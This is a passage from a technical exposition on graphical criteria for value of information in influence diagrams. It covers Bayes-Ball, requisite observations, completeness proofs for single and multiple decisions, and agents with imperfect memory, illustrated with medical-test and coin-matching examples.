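3. At Disease, which is unobserved, it turns around and goes to the children, Health and Result. Health has no children, so that branch ends.
4. At Result, which is observed, it goes back to the parents, Disease and Calibration.
5. From Calibration it can only return to Result, where it has no new moves.

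The ball has reached Disease, Result and Calibration but not Report, so the first three are requisite and Report is nonrequisite. One run tests all four variables, because whether the ball reaches a node doesn't depend on whether that node is observed.

The method also handles indirect evidence. If the doctor saw only the report, the ball would pass down through Result to Report, bounce back up to Result and continue to Calibration. The machine's state would then be requisite, as the rule about a collider's descendants implies.

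The algorithm also finds which probabilities the doctor might need to choose a treatment. They belong to the nodes from which the ball moves, or would move, towards parents. In this run those nodes are Health, Disease, Result and Calibration, so the typist's error rate isn't needed. If the doctor also observed Calibration, the ball would stop there, and the doctor would no longer need to know how common broken machines are.

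To stop the ball from circling forever, the algorithm marks each node when it sends the ball to the node's parents and again when it sends it to the node's children, and it never does either twice for the same node. The running time is therefore at most proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows. The fastest earlier method for decision problems, published by Shachter in 1990, took time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the number of decisions. For one decision the two bounds are the same. With several decisions, Bayes-Ball is faster because it starts at the last one and resumes the same run for each earlier one. However, Nielsen and Jensen showed that this version can fail to identify exactly which past observations matter.

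### How the test developed

The first papers used the test to make influence diagrams easier to solve. In *A Note About Redundancy in Influence Diagrams*, Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998) pointed out that unnecessary arrows can increase the solution time exponentially. Each redundant yes-or-no observation doubles the number of cases a policy must cover. They gave a graphical criterion for finding unnecessary arrows so that an analyst can delete them.

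Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's 1998 criterion allows only one utility node. Shachter's Bayes-Ball, published the same year, allows several, but Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that Shachter was less formal about what makes an observation requisite. Lauritzen and Nilsson's definition covers several utilities and decision-makers who forget, and it agrees with Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's criterion for ordinary influence diagrams with a single utility.

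*Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of dependence when some variables are decisions: whether a decision affects another variable (responsiveness), whether observing a variable before deciding improves the decision (materiality), and whether variables are statistically dependent when every decision is optimal. This section is about materiality. In a fully specified model, an observation is material if deleting its information link lowers the maximum expected utility.

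### Deleting several observations at once

Deleting every observation that is immaterial on its own can lower the expected utility. An analyst with a complete model might make this mistake after calculating the loss from deleting each observation separately. Suppose the doctor has two identical sensors that always show correctly whether the patient is sick. With both, the expected utility is 94. Removing only one sensor leaves it at 94, because the other provides the same information, so each is immaterial. Removing both lowers it to 80.

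Sensors that make independent errors can cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the doctor runs the good test twice, with errors that are independent given the patient's condition. The best rule is to treat only if both results are positive, and the pair is worth 8.88. One run alone is worth 8.8, so the second adds just 0.08. An analyst who dropped every observation that added less than 0.1 to the rest would drop both runs and lose 8.88.

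The graph test avoids this mistake. The path Sensor A ← Disease → Health is active even when the doctor has seen Sensor B, so Sensor A is requisite. By the same argument, Sensor B is requisite too. The graph doesn't show that the sensors always agree, and in other models with the same graph they sometimes disagree.

When two observations really are nonrequisite, deleting both links is safe. The reason is a fact about d-separation called the intersection property. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two observations, and let $Z$ contain the decision and its remaining observations. Then

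$$X\perp U_D\mid Z\cup\{Y\}\quad\text{and}\quad Y\perp U_D\mid Z\cup\{X\}\quad\text{imply}\quad \{X,Y\}\perp U_D\mid Z.$$

Everitt and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If the conclusion is false, then given $Z$ there is an active path from a utility in $U_D$ to $X$ or $Y$. Suppose the path, starting from the utility, reaches $X$ first. The part up to $X$ does not contain $Y$, so also observing $Y$ cannot block it. Then $X$ is not d-separated from $U_D$ given $Z$ and $Y$, which contradicts the first assumption. The same argument works if the path reaches $Y$ first.

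Given the intersection property, the earlier proof that a nonrequisite observation is worth nothing also applies to the pair, if $x$ stands for the values of both. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of nonrequisite observations, so an optimal policy can ignore all of them at once.

Probabilities in a particular model need not have this property. Once one of the identical sensors has been read, the other adds no information about the disease, even though the pair is highly informative. In the graph, if a path from Health reaches one sensor first, the other sensor cannot block that part of the path.

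Observations can also be worthless separately but valuable together. In the earlier game with two fair coins, suppose a bettor receives 1 for correctly predicting whether the player wins. Seeing either coin alone is worth nothing to the bettor, but seeing both is worth 0.5. The graph test doesn't rule out either coin, because both have arrows into the prize. If the test rules out two variables separately, given the same existing observations, it also rules out the pair, because a set is d-separated when every path from each of its members is blocked. Shachter warns against applying this reasoning to independences that hold only for particular probabilities, as in the coin game.

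Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that a nonrequisite link stays nonrequisite after the analyst deletes another one. The order of deletion therefore doesn't matter, and every graph has a unique minimal reduction, in which all the remaining information links are requisite. If the graph has a single decision, one round of testing finds every link to delete. If it has several, deleting a link into one decision can make a link into another nonrequisite, so the analyst may have to repeat the test.

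## Why the one-decision test cannot be improved

The graph test for a single decision never rules out a useful observation. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proved that it also rules out every observation that any test based only on the graph could rule out. Their theorem applies to any variable $X$ that is not a descendant of the decision $D$. Add the link $X\to D$, and let $U_D$ again be the utilities that the decision can affect and $O$ its other observations. Then

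$$\text{the graph admits value of information for }X\iff X\not\perp U_D\mid\{D\}\cup O.$$

The left-to-right direction is soundness, which was already shown. The new part is completeness, which says that if $X$ is requisite, then $X$ has positive value in at least one model with that graph. A stricter test would rule out some requisite variable, and would therefore be wrong about a model in which that variable has positive value.

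### Dependence is not enough

Proving that the test cannot be improved takes more than the completeness of d-separation. Completeness means that if $D$ and $O$ do not d-separate $X$ from $U_D$, then some model with the graph makes a utility depend on $X$ given $D$ and $O$. But an observation has value only if it changes which action is best, and a utility can depend on $X$ without that happening.

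Three games with the same graph show the gap. In each game, a player sees a fair coin $X$ (0 or 1) and then chooses $D$ (0 or 1). $X$ and $D$ both have arrows into the payoff.

- In the spread game, the payoff is $D$ plus a random amount. The amount is exactly 5 if $X=0$, and either 0 or 10 with equal chance if $X=1$.
- In the bonus game, the payoff is $D+5X$.
- In the matching game, the payoff is 1 if $D=X$ and 0 otherwise.

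The table gives the expected payoff for each coin and choice.

| Game | $X=0$, $D=0$ | $X=0$, $D=1$ | $X=1$, $D=0$ | $X=1$, $D=1$ | Value of seeing $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Bonus | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Matching | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the spread game, the coin affects how variable the payoff is but not its average. In the bonus game, it affects the average, but choosing 1 is better by the same amount either way. The better choice depends on the coin only in the matching game. The completeness of d-separation guarantees a model in which the payoff depends on $X$, but that model could resemble the spread game or the bonus game.

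In their 2019 preprint, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues say the proof still needs a difference in conditional expected utility. The bonus game has that difference, but observing its coin is still worthless, so strictly the proof needs a model in which the best action changes. The models they go on to build have this property.

### An earlier attempt and a parallel result

Nielsen and Jensen had announced a complete criterion in 1999. They call an observation "required" if the optimal choice depends on it in at least one model. Their theorem covers several decisions, but with only one it reduces to the rule that $X$ is required if it is not d-separated from a utility that the decision can affect, given everything known at the decision. This conditioning set includes $X$ itself, which is the mistake that Everitt and colleagues found.

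Taking $X$ out of the set repairs the criterion, but the argument for it has a second fault. Nielsen and Jensen reason that $X$ is required if the probabilities of the variables that determine the utility vary with $X$. As Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote, this establishes only dependence. The coin in the bonus game meets the condition, yet observing it is worthless. $X$ might still be useful in some other model on the same graph, but a proof has to construct such a model for every graph. Nielsen and Jensen call this half of their theorem "apparent from the examples", but they construct models for only a handful of diagrams.

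The fault in Nielsen and Jensen's completeness proof was easy to miss. The 2019 preprint still credited them with a proof and questioned only whether "required" meant the same as "requisite". Two years later, the published paper described its proof as the first correct one, but also as most similar to Nielsen and Jensen's.

Lee and Bareinboim reached the same graphical condition in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020). Everitt and colleagues describe that paper and a 2020 paper on imitation learning by Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim as independent discoveries. Lee and Bareinboim do, however, cite the 2019 preprint for the one-decision case.

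The property they characterise differs slightly from value. They take a policy, average one observation out of it, and check whether the expected payoff changes. For example, the doctor's weak test has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5. Treating only after a positive result has an expected payoff of 77.4. Averaging the result out of this policy means treating a random 53% of patients, which lowers the expected payoff to 75.3. By this standard the result matters, even though its value is zero because treating everyone yields 80. With one decision, both properties lead to the same test on the graph, because each requires only that a suitable model exists.

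### Matching a coin

The proof of completeness shows how to build a model on any graph in which $X$ is requisite. It uses two paths, which Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) call the control path and the info path in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. The control path is a directed path from $D$ to a utility $U$. The info path connects $X$ to the same utility and is active given $D$ and $O$. Both must exist if $X$ is requisite.

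In the simplest case, the control path is $D\to U$ and the info path is $X\to U$, and the recipe gives the matching game. A player who sees the coin always matches it and gets 1, while a player who doesn't see it gets 0.5 on average whatever they do, so the value of seeing $X$ is $1-0.5=0.5$.

A longer info path without colliders has a single source, from which arrows lead to $X$ in one direction and to $U$ in the other. (If the path runs forwards from $X$ to $U$, the source is $X$ itself.) The recipe makes the source a fair coin, and each later node copies its parent on the path. Nodes on the control path copy the decision in the same way. $U$ is 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. All other nodes, including any other utilities, are constant.

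The other observations do not reveal the coin. One could do so only if it were on the info path, where it would hold a copy of the coin. The info path is active, and an observed node in a chain or a fork would block it, so the other observations are off the path, where they are constant.

In the doctor's graph, the info path for the test result is Result ← Disease → Health. Under the recipe, half the patients are sick, the test is always right, and Health is 1 for sick patients who get the drug and healthy patients who don't, and 0 for everyone else. Seeing the test result is then worth 0.5.

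### Decoding a collider

Copying doesn't work across a collider. On the path Calibration → Result ← Disease → Health, the machine's calibration alone gives no evidence about the disease, so we have to construct the model so that calibration is useful in combination with the result.

The path is $X\to C\leftarrow Q\to U$, and the decision-maker already observes $C$. Let $X$ and $Q$ be independent fair bits, and let $C=X\oplus Q$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The utility is 1 if $D=Q$ and 0 otherwise.

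| $X$ | $Q$ | $C=X\oplus Q$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

If the decision-maker sees only $C=0$, the row could be the first, where $Q=0$, or the last, where $Q=1$. The two rows are equally likely, so any guess is right half the time, and the same goes for $C=1$. Seeing $X$ as well identifies the row, so the decision-maker can choose $D=X\oplus C$, which always equals $Q$, and expected utility rises from 0.5 to 1. Without $C$, $X$ would be worthless because it is independent of $Q$.

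Van Merwijk and colleagues describe the same trick as decryption. $C$ is like an encrypted copy of $Q$, and $X$ is the key.

In the doctor's example, half the patients are sick and half the machines are wired backwards, so they report the sick as healthy and the healthy as sick. If the doctor doesn't know which type of machine she has, a positive result is no evidence about whether the patient is sick. Once she knows the type, she can identify every sick patient from the result.

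### Any number of colliders

An info path with $m$ colliders has $m+1$ sources. If a dashed arrow stands for one or more ordinary arrows in the same direction, the path looks like this:

$$X\dashleftarrow S_0\dashrightarrow C_1\dashleftarrow S_1\dashrightarrow\cdots\dashrightarrow C_m\dashleftarrow S_m\dashrightarrow U.$$

The first source $S_0$ may also be $X$ itself. The general recipe is:

1. Make every source an independent fair bit, and let $X$ copy $S_0$.
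2. Set each collider to the exclusive-or of the sources on either side of it, $C_i=S_{i-1}\oplus S_i$.
3. Pass the value of each collider to an observation $O_i$. This is the collider itself if the decision-maker observes it, and otherwise an observed descendant.
4. Let $U$ be 1 if $D=S_m$ and 0 otherwise.
5. Let the nodes in between copy their predecessors, and keep the rest of the graph constant.

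Someone who sees $X$ and all the $O_i$ can recover the last source:

$$X\oplus O_1\oplus\cdots\oplus O_m=S_0\oplus(S_0\oplus S_1)\oplus\cdots\oplus(S_{m-1}\oplus S_m)=S_m.$$

Every source except the last appears twice and cancels out, so the policy that sets $D$ to this value always earns 1.

Without $X$, the observations show only where neighbouring sources differ. Flipping all the sources at once leaves every $O_i$ unchanged but changes $S_m$. With two colliders, for example, the sources 1, 0, 0 and the sources 0, 1, 1 both give $O_1=1$ and $O_2=0$. Both cases are equally likely, so no choice of $D$ is right more than half the time. The value of $X$ is again 0.5. Everitt and colleagues use −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and products instead of exclusive-ors. Their utility is $D\cdot S_m$, so their value of $X$ is 1.

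A complete proof must also handle overlapping paths. The control path and the info path may meet before they reach the utility, as they would if Disease and Treatment both affected Recovery and only Recovery affected Health. In that case, the node where the paths meet compares the decision with the last source, and the later nodes copy the result.

The routes from two colliders to their observations can also overlap, so that one node has to carry two bits. The 2019 preprint gives a shared observation two components, one for each bit. The 2021 paper instead reroutes the info path through the node where the routes meet, which becomes a collider and replaces the two original ones. Each rerouting leaves fewer colliders, so the process must end.

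The recipe is for one decision. Carey and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with several, because a later decision may match the coin without relying on the earlier one.

### Possible value and typical value

The theorem guarantees one model in which a requisite observation has positive value. The models in its proof don't depend on perfectly fair coins, though they look contrived. If the coin in the matching game comes up 1 with probability $p$, seeing it is worth $1-\max(p,1-p)$, which is positive unless the outcome is certain. The same formula holds in the exclusive-or model if $Q$ is fair and $X$ is 1 with probability $p$. For example, if only 10% of the machines are wired backwards, knowing the type is still worth 0.1.

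A much stronger result holds for dependence. Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, a 1995 paper with a later online date, proved that almost all discrete distributions on a graph are faithful. A faithful distribution has no independences beyond those that d-separation finds. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities, so choosing the probabilities at random would produce an exception with probability zero.

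*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves the related result that the faithful networks on a graph form an open and dense set. This means that a faithful network stays faithful under any small enough change, and every unfaithful one has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. The proof of density mixes a little of a faithful network's probabilities into those of an unfaithful one. In the game where two fair coins must match, slightly biasing the coins makes the network faithful.

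Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the graph can overestimate what an agent has reason to observe, and they guessed that Meek's result would carry over. The weak disease test is a counterexample. A doctor who acted on that test would lose 2.6 compared with treating everyone. Small changes in the test's sensitivity or specificity, the payoffs or the frequency of the disease would change the size of the loss but not turn it into a gain. The test is therefore worthless throughout a region of models with positive volume.

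Two variables are independent only if certain products of probabilities are exactly equal, and almost any change to those probabilities breaks the equality. An observation, by contrast, is worthless if one action is best after every result. That condition is a set of inequalities, and if the action is best by a clear margin, it stays best when the numbers change slightly.

The doctor's problem gives a feel for how large the worthless region can be. Keep the same payoffs and suppose that a share $p$ of patients is sick, with $p$ at least 20%. Pick a test's specificity $c$ and its miss rate $f$ (one minus the sensitivity) at random, each uniformly between 0 and 1. We can assume that $f\le c$, because swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" turns any other test into one of this kind. With $p$ in place of 30%, the earlier formula for the value of a test is positive when

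$$20(1-p)\,c>80p\,f,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{f}{c}<\frac{1-p}{4p}.$$

The tests with $f\le c$ fill a triangle. Those that satisfy this condition make up a fraction $(1-p)/4p$ of its area, and the rest are worthless.

| Patients with the disease | Random tests that are worth nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 97% |

Almost all of these tests are correlated with the disease. Real tests are more accurate than random ones, so the figures overstate how often a real test is useless. Still, the share of useless tests rises steeply as the case for treating everyone gets stronger.

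*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) gives conditions under which the marginal value of very weak information is infinite, zero, or positive and finite. In the doctor's problem, it is positive and finite when 20% of patients are sick. Treating and not treating are then equally good, and a test is worth $16(c-f)$, so even a slightly informative one helps. The marginal value is zero when 30% are sick, because treating is then strictly better and a test has to reach a certain accuracy before it is worth anything.

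An analyst who finds that a variable is requisite can therefore conclude little about its value without numbers, though sometimes a more detailed graph is enough. The payoff in the bonus game is the sum of one part that depends on the choice and another that depends on the coin. If the analyst draws these parts as two utility nodes, the test leaves out the coin's part, because the decision cannot affect it, and the coin becomes nonrequisite. This is consistent with the theorem, because the new graph can no longer represent the matching game. Similarly, Shachter's extra rule for nodes that are exact functions of their parents can rule out more observations than the plain test, because it uses a fact that the arrows do not express.

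## Several decisions by an agent that remembers enough

When a problem has several decisions, what an observation is worth at one of them can depend on what the agent sees and does at the others. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's blood group and decides what to write in the chart. By the next day she has forgotten what she wrote. She looks at the chart, and at a wristband that shows the blood group, and chooses blood for a transfusion. Let $X$ be the blood group, $D_1$ the decision about the chart, $M$ the chart entry, $D_2$ the choice of blood and $U$ the patient's outcome. The graph has six arrows:

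- $X\to D_1$
- $D_1\to M$
- $M\to D_2$
- $X\to D_2$
- $D_2\to U$
- $X\to U$

Reading the blood group on the first day does not help the doctor, because the wristband will show it again before the choice that matters. But the one-decision test does not rule this observation out. $D_1$ can affect the outcome through the chart, and the blood group affects the outcome directly, so $X$ is requisite for $D_1$. A test for several decisions must account for how the later decision depends on the chart.

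### Solving the last decision first

The usual way to solve a problem with several decisions is to work backwards from the last one. This works if the best rule for the last decision is the same whatever rules the agent followed earlier, and likewise for each decision before it. A graph is called soluble if it guarantees this.

In the definition that van Merwijk and colleagues give, each decision $D_i$ gets an extra parent $\Pi_i$, a chance node that stands for the rule used at $D_i$. The graph is soluble if there is an order $D_1,\dots,D_n$ of the decisions such that, for every $i$,

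$$\{\Pi_1,\dots,\Pi_{i-1}\}\perp U_{D_i}\mid\{D_i\}\cup \mathrm{pa}(D_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(D_i)$ contains the observations of $D_i$, and $U_{D_i}$ contains the utilities that $D_i$ can affect. Once the agent has made its observations and is considering an action, knowing the earlier rules would not help it predict those utilities.

In the chart example, we check the paths from $\Pi_1$ to $U$ when the doctor knows $M$ and $X$. $M$ blocks the path $\Pi_1\to D_1\to M\to D_2\to U$. The path $\Pi_1\to D_1\leftarrow X\to U$ has a collider at $D_1$, which is open because the doctor observes its descendant $M$, but $X$ blocks the path. The graph is therefore soluble, even though the doctor forgets $D_1$.

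If the patient had no wristband, the second path would be active. To interpret the chart, the doctor would have to know how she had written it, and the graph would be insoluble.

If an agent never forgets and makes its decisions in a fixed order, its graph is soluble. Every path from an earlier rule $\Pi_j$ starts with $\Pi_j\to D_j$. If the path then follows an arrow out of $D_j$, $D_j$ blocks it, because the agent remembers that decision. If the path instead goes backwards to something the agent observed before choosing $D_j$, that observation blocks it, because the agent remembers that too.

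Van Merwijk and colleagues credit their definition to Nilsson and Lauritzen, whose original condition is slightly stricter. It requires d-separation from the other unsolved decisions and their observations, not only from the rules. Suppose two clerks work separately on unrelated tasks, and each sees only the fact that matters for the other's task. The graph is soluble by the newer definition because neither clerk needs to know the other's rule, but it is not soluble by the original one because what each clerk sees helps predict the payoff from the other's task.

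To solve a soluble graph, Nilsson and Lauritzen assume that the agent makes all decisions before the last at random, with every action equally likely. They find the best rule for the last decision under this assumption, and solubility ensures that the rule remains best when the earlier decisions are not random. They turn the last decision into a chance node that follows the rule, then move on to the decision before it.

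### Deleting one link at a time

Nilsson and Lauritzen's procedure for finding useless observations repeats the one-decision test:

1. Find an information link that is nonrequisite in the current graph.
2. Delete it.
3. Test the remaining links again, and stop when all of them are requisite.

In the chart example, the procedure deletes two of the three information links.

| Link | In the original graph | After deleting $M\to D_2$ |
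|---|---|---|
| $M\to D_2$ | Nonrequisite | Deleted |
| $X\to D_1$ | Requisite | Nonrequisite |
| $X\to D_2$ | Requisite | Requisite |

The first link to remove is $M\to D_2$. The chart entry could give the doctor information about the outcome only through the path $M\leftarrow D_1\leftarrow X\to U$, and the wristband blocks that path at $X$. Without this link, nothing the doctor writes can affect the patient, so $D_1$ no longer affects any utility. The link $X\to D_1$ is then nonrequisite and can be removed too. The remaining link, $X\to D_2$, stays because the best choice of blood depends on the blood group.

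Each deletion leaves the maximum expected utility unchanged, for the same reason as with one decision. If we fix the rules of an optimal policy for every decision except the one under test, those other decisions behave like chance nodes. The problem then has only one decision, and we already know that the best rule for it can ignore a nonrequisite observation. This argument does not need the graph to be soluble.

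It also follows that $X$ was worth nothing to $D_1$ in the original graph, where it still counted as requisite. Deleting both links does not lower the doctor's expected utility. Deleting only $X\to D_1$ leaves her with at least as much information, so it does not lower her expected utility either.

The order of the deletions does not affect the final graph, but it matters to an analyst who wants to visit each decision only once. An analyst working forwards through the chart example would test $D_1$ first and keep its link from $X$, then delete $M\to D_2$ and stop too early. In a soluble graph, a single pass from the last decision to the first is enough, and it takes time at most proportional to the number of decisions multiplied by the size of the graph.

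Nilsson and Lauritzen illustrate this with a diagram in which an agent that remembers everything makes four decisions. The backward pass first shows that the agent can ignore the first and third decisions when making the fourth, and then that it can ignore the first when making the third. After these deletions, the largest group of variables that their algorithm handles together has four members. An established method that works on the original diagram needs a group of six. If every variable has two values, the largest table has 16 entries instead of 64.

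### A complete test for soluble graphs

Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that their procedure never deletes a useful link. For more than twenty years, nobody proved that it deletes every link that a graph-based test could delete. The only earlier attempt to prove completeness for several decisions, by Nielsen and Jensen, was faulty.

In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues, who also added the test to an open-source software library, supplied the missing half. Let $X$ be a chance node with a link into a decision $D$ in a soluble graph. Then

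$$\text{the graph admits value of information for }X\text{ at }D\iff X\to D\text{ survives the repeated deletions.}$$

To test a variable that the agent does not yet observe, the analyst first adds the link, as with one decision. But the new graph must also be soluble, and sometimes it isn't. Suppose there is no wristband and the doctor does not know the blood group on either day. That graph is soluble, because she has nothing to record and learns nothing from the chart entry. Adding the link $X\to D_1$ to find out whether a blood test on the first day would be worthwhile makes the graph insoluble, so the theorem does not apply.

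### When a later decision already has the answer

To prove the theorem, one has to find, for every link that survives, a model in which it has positive value. With one decision, the recipe is to make a coin flip and pay the agent for matching it. Carey and colleagues use a graph with two decisions to show how this can fail. It is the chart graph with two more chance nodes, $Q$ and $W$, and four more arrows:

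- $M\to W$
- $Q\to W$
- $W\to D_2$
- $Q\to U$

Now every link remains. When the agent observes $W$, the path $M\to W\leftarrow Q\to U$ is active, so $M$ is requisite for $D_2$. $D_1$ can then affect the utility through $M$ and $D_2$, so $X$ stays requisite for $D_1$. By the theorem, seeing $X$ at $D_1$ has positive value in some model.

The one-decision recipe does not produce such a model. The control path from $D_1$ is $D_1\to M\to D_2\to U$, and the info path from $X$ is $X\to U$. Under the recipe, $X$ is a fair coin, $M$ copies $D_1$, and the utility is 1 if $D_2$ matches $X$. An agent can get this utility by copying the coin at $D_1$ and repeating the message at $D_2$. But $D_2$ has its own link from $X$, so the agent can also do anything at $D_1$ and match the coin at $D_2$, which means that seeing the coin at $D_1$ has no value in this model.

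Changing the coin's probabilities would not help, since the agent sees the same coin at both decisions. The agent needs a reason to use the message from the earlier decision when it makes the later one.

Van Merwijk and colleagues provide one by making the message determine what the agent learns next. In Carey and colleagues' version, the repaired model works like a game with two closed boxes, numbered 0 and 1. Each box contains a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a fair coin $X$ picks one of the boxes. The player sees the coin and opens a box. Later the player sees the coin again, names a box and states which bit is in it. The player earns one point for naming the box that the coin picked and another for correctly stating the bit in the named box.

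In symbols, $Q=(Q_0,Q_1)$ is the pair of hidden bits, $M$ copies $D_1$, and $W=Q_M$ is the bit in the opened box. The second decision is a pair $(I,J)$, where $I$ is the number of a box and $J$ is a claim about its contents. If $[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, the payoff is

$$U=[I=X]+[Q_I=J].$$

We can solve this game backwards. By the second decision, the player knows which box the coin picked, which box is open, and what is in the open one. The table gives the expected score for each choice of name, assuming the player states the contents as well as possible.

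| Which box is open | Name the coin's box | Name the open box |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's box | 2 | 2 |
| The other box | 1.5 | 1 |

Naming the coin's box is therefore always best. If that box is closed, the player guesses its contents and is right half the time. This rule is best no matter how the player chose which box to open, as solubility requires.

At the first decision, a player who sees the coin opens the box it picked and always scores 2. A player who doesn't see it opens the right box half the time, so the expected score is $0.5\times 2+0.5\times 1.5=1.75$. Seeing the coin at the first decision is therefore worth 0.25, even though the player will see it again before the second.

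All three additions are needed. Without the second point, the player would not care which box was open. With two hidden bits, opening one box gives no information about the other. The payoff uses the index $I$ to determine which box the player's claim refers to, so the player can be sure of both points only by repeating the number $M$ of the open box. The later decision thus passes the first decision's message on to the payoff.

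A message needs one box for each of its possible values. In this game, the second decision has four possible answers, so if a third decision had to pass those answers on, it would need a new set of four boxes.

### The proof for any number of decisions

The general proof combines many such games, and van Merwijk and colleagues introduce three tools to organize them. One of them, a system, is the set of paths that the one-decision recipe needs for a single information link: a control path, an info path, and a shortest directed path from each collider on the info path to the decision. The box game has two systems. The first, for the link $X\to D_1$, consists of the paths on which the recipe failed. The second, for $M\to D_2$, has the control path $D_2\to U$ and the info path $M\to W\leftarrow Q\to U$, and the agent observes the collider $W$ directly.

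A tree of systems records which decisions must pass on messages for others. The first system's control path runs through the link $M\to D_2$, so the second system becomes its child in the tree. In general, the proof starts with a system for the link whose value is in question, adds a child for every information link that its paths cross on the way to the utility, and then does the same for each child.

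This is why the proof needs the fully pruned graph. In the chart example, $X\to D_1$ passes the one-decision test at first, but its control path crosses $M\to D_2$. That link is nonrequisite, so it has no info path, and no game could make the doctor rely on the chart. In the pruned graph every link is requisite, so every link that a path crosses has its own system. The tree is finite because solubility ensures that each child's decision comes later than its parent's.

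Systems can overlap, and a node in several of them may have to serve several functions at once. In the box game, $U$ scores both the name and the claim. Two utility nodes would be easier to reason about, one with arrows from $X$ and $D_2$ and the other with arrows from $Q$ and $D_2$. The proof makes changes of this kind by copying nodes and deleting arrows, and graph homomorphisms guarantee that a result about the new graph also holds for the original.

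A homomorphism here is a map from each node of the new graph to the node it came from. It must meet four conditions:

- Each node has the same type as its original.
- Each arrow in the new graph either follows an arrow of the original graph or connects two copies of one node.
- If a decision observes a variable in the original graph, every copy of the decision observes every copy of the variable.
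- Any two copies of the same decision have an arrow between them.

Under these conditions, an analyst can fold a model of the new graph back into the original one. Copies of a chance node or a decision become components of a single variable, as $I$ and $J$ are components of $D_2$, and copies of a utility node are summed. Policies on the two graphs correspond one to one, and corresponding policies have the same expected utility. If an observation has positive value in the new graph, the observation it was copied from has at least as much value in the folded model. The new graph is soluble whenever the original is.

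The third condition forbids the proof from deleting information links. Without this condition, the proof could make the first box-game recipe work by hiding the coin from $D_2$, even though the agent would still see the coin at $D_2$ in the original graph.

With these tools, the proof rebuilds the graph so that the systems overlap only where they must. It makes a separate copy of each node for each job the node does. If an info path leaves $X$ against an arrow, as in $X\leftarrow Y$, the proof adds an observed copy of $X$ that acts as a collider between $X$ and $Y$. This copy can then hold a coded message, with $X$ as the key. The proof also deletes arrows that no system uses, except information links.

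Some decisions will still observe nodes from other systems. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove by d-separation that these extra observations cannot reveal the hidden bits of a decision's own game, apart from the bit that decision is supposed to learn. They then argue backwards from the last decision, which can get its full reward only by passing on its message correctly. Given that it does, the decision before it must do the same, and so on back to the decision at the root of the tree. That decision must report $X$, a fair coin flip that none of its other observations help to predict. Without the link from $X$, it would sometimes report $X$ incorrectly, so the link has positive value.

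### Remembering a past decision

The theorem applies only when the observed variable is a chance node. When the variable is a remembered decision, the test can keep a link that has no value in any model. Van Merwijk and colleagues give a counterexample with two decisions, $D$ and $D'$, and the arrows $D\to D'$, $D'\to U$ and $D\to U$. The graph is soluble, and $D$ is requisite for $D'$ because $D$ affects the utility directly, but remembering $D$ has no value.

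Suppose the agent receives 1 if its two decisions match. It can plan in advance to choose 0 both times, so it doesn't need to remember its first choice when it makes the second. For any other payoff, the agent can likewise pick the best pair of actions at the start, because randomising never beats the best deterministic policy.

If $D$ were a chance node, this would be the matching game, in which seeing the coin is worth 0.5. But an agent can plan its own decisions, unlike the outcome of a coin flip. Carey and colleagues call a decision implied by a set of variables if, under a deterministic policy, knowing those variables is enough to work out the decision. In the counterexample, $D$ has no observations, so the policy alone determines it.

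However, an analyst can't simply delete all links from past decisions. Suppose $D$ now observes a fair coin $A$ that $D'$ does not see, and two utilities replace the single one. The first pays 1 if $D$ matches the coin, and the second pays 1 if $D'$ matches $D$. The graph is still soluble. An agent that remembers $D$ copies the coin, then repeats its own choice, and earns 2. An agent that forgets $D$ has to choose between following the coin and being predictable, so it earns at most 1.5 on average, which makes remembering $D$ worth 0.5.

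A complete test would have to keep the link from $D$ to $D'$ in this graph and delete it in the counterexample. Carey and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet proved a test complete for several decisions by an agent that remembers enough.

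## Several decisions by an agent that forgets

An agent that forgets can use its earlier actions to send messages to itself. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The agent sees a fair coin $X$ and makes a first decision $D_1$. It then forgets the coin but remembers $D_1$, makes a second decision $D_2$, and earns 1 if $D_2$ matches the coin. The graph is $X\to D_1\to D_2\to U$, plus an arrow $X\to U$.

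An agent that copies the coin at $D_1$ and repeats that choice at $D_2$ always earns 1. If it can't remember its choice at $D_1$, any choice at $D_2$ matches the coin half the time, so remembering the first decision is worth 0.5. The chart plays the same role in the blood-group example if the patient has no wristband.

The first decision needs enough options to record what the agent saw. If the coin is replaced with a die, $D_2$ names one of the six faces, and $D_1$ still has only two options, then the agent can make at most two different guesses at $D_2$. It is therefore right at most a third of the time, compared with a sixth without the memory. Remembering $D_1$ is worth 1/6, while seeing the die again would be worth 5/6. Lee and Bareinboim prove more generally that an agent loses nothing by observing whatever it saw when making an earlier decision instead of observing the decision itself.

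### No decision to solve first

The coin game is insoluble. Let $\Pi_1$ be the rule used at $D_1$. When the agent knows $D_1$ and is choosing $D_2$, the path $\Pi_1\to D_1\leftarrow X\to U$ is active. If the agent copied the coin at $D_1$, it should repeat that action at $D_2$, but if it did the opposite of the coin, it should switch to the other action.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as strategic reliance, which means that the best rule for one decision depends on the rule chosen for another. In the coin game, each decision relies on the other, because the best rule for $D_1$ also depends on what the agent will do with the message.

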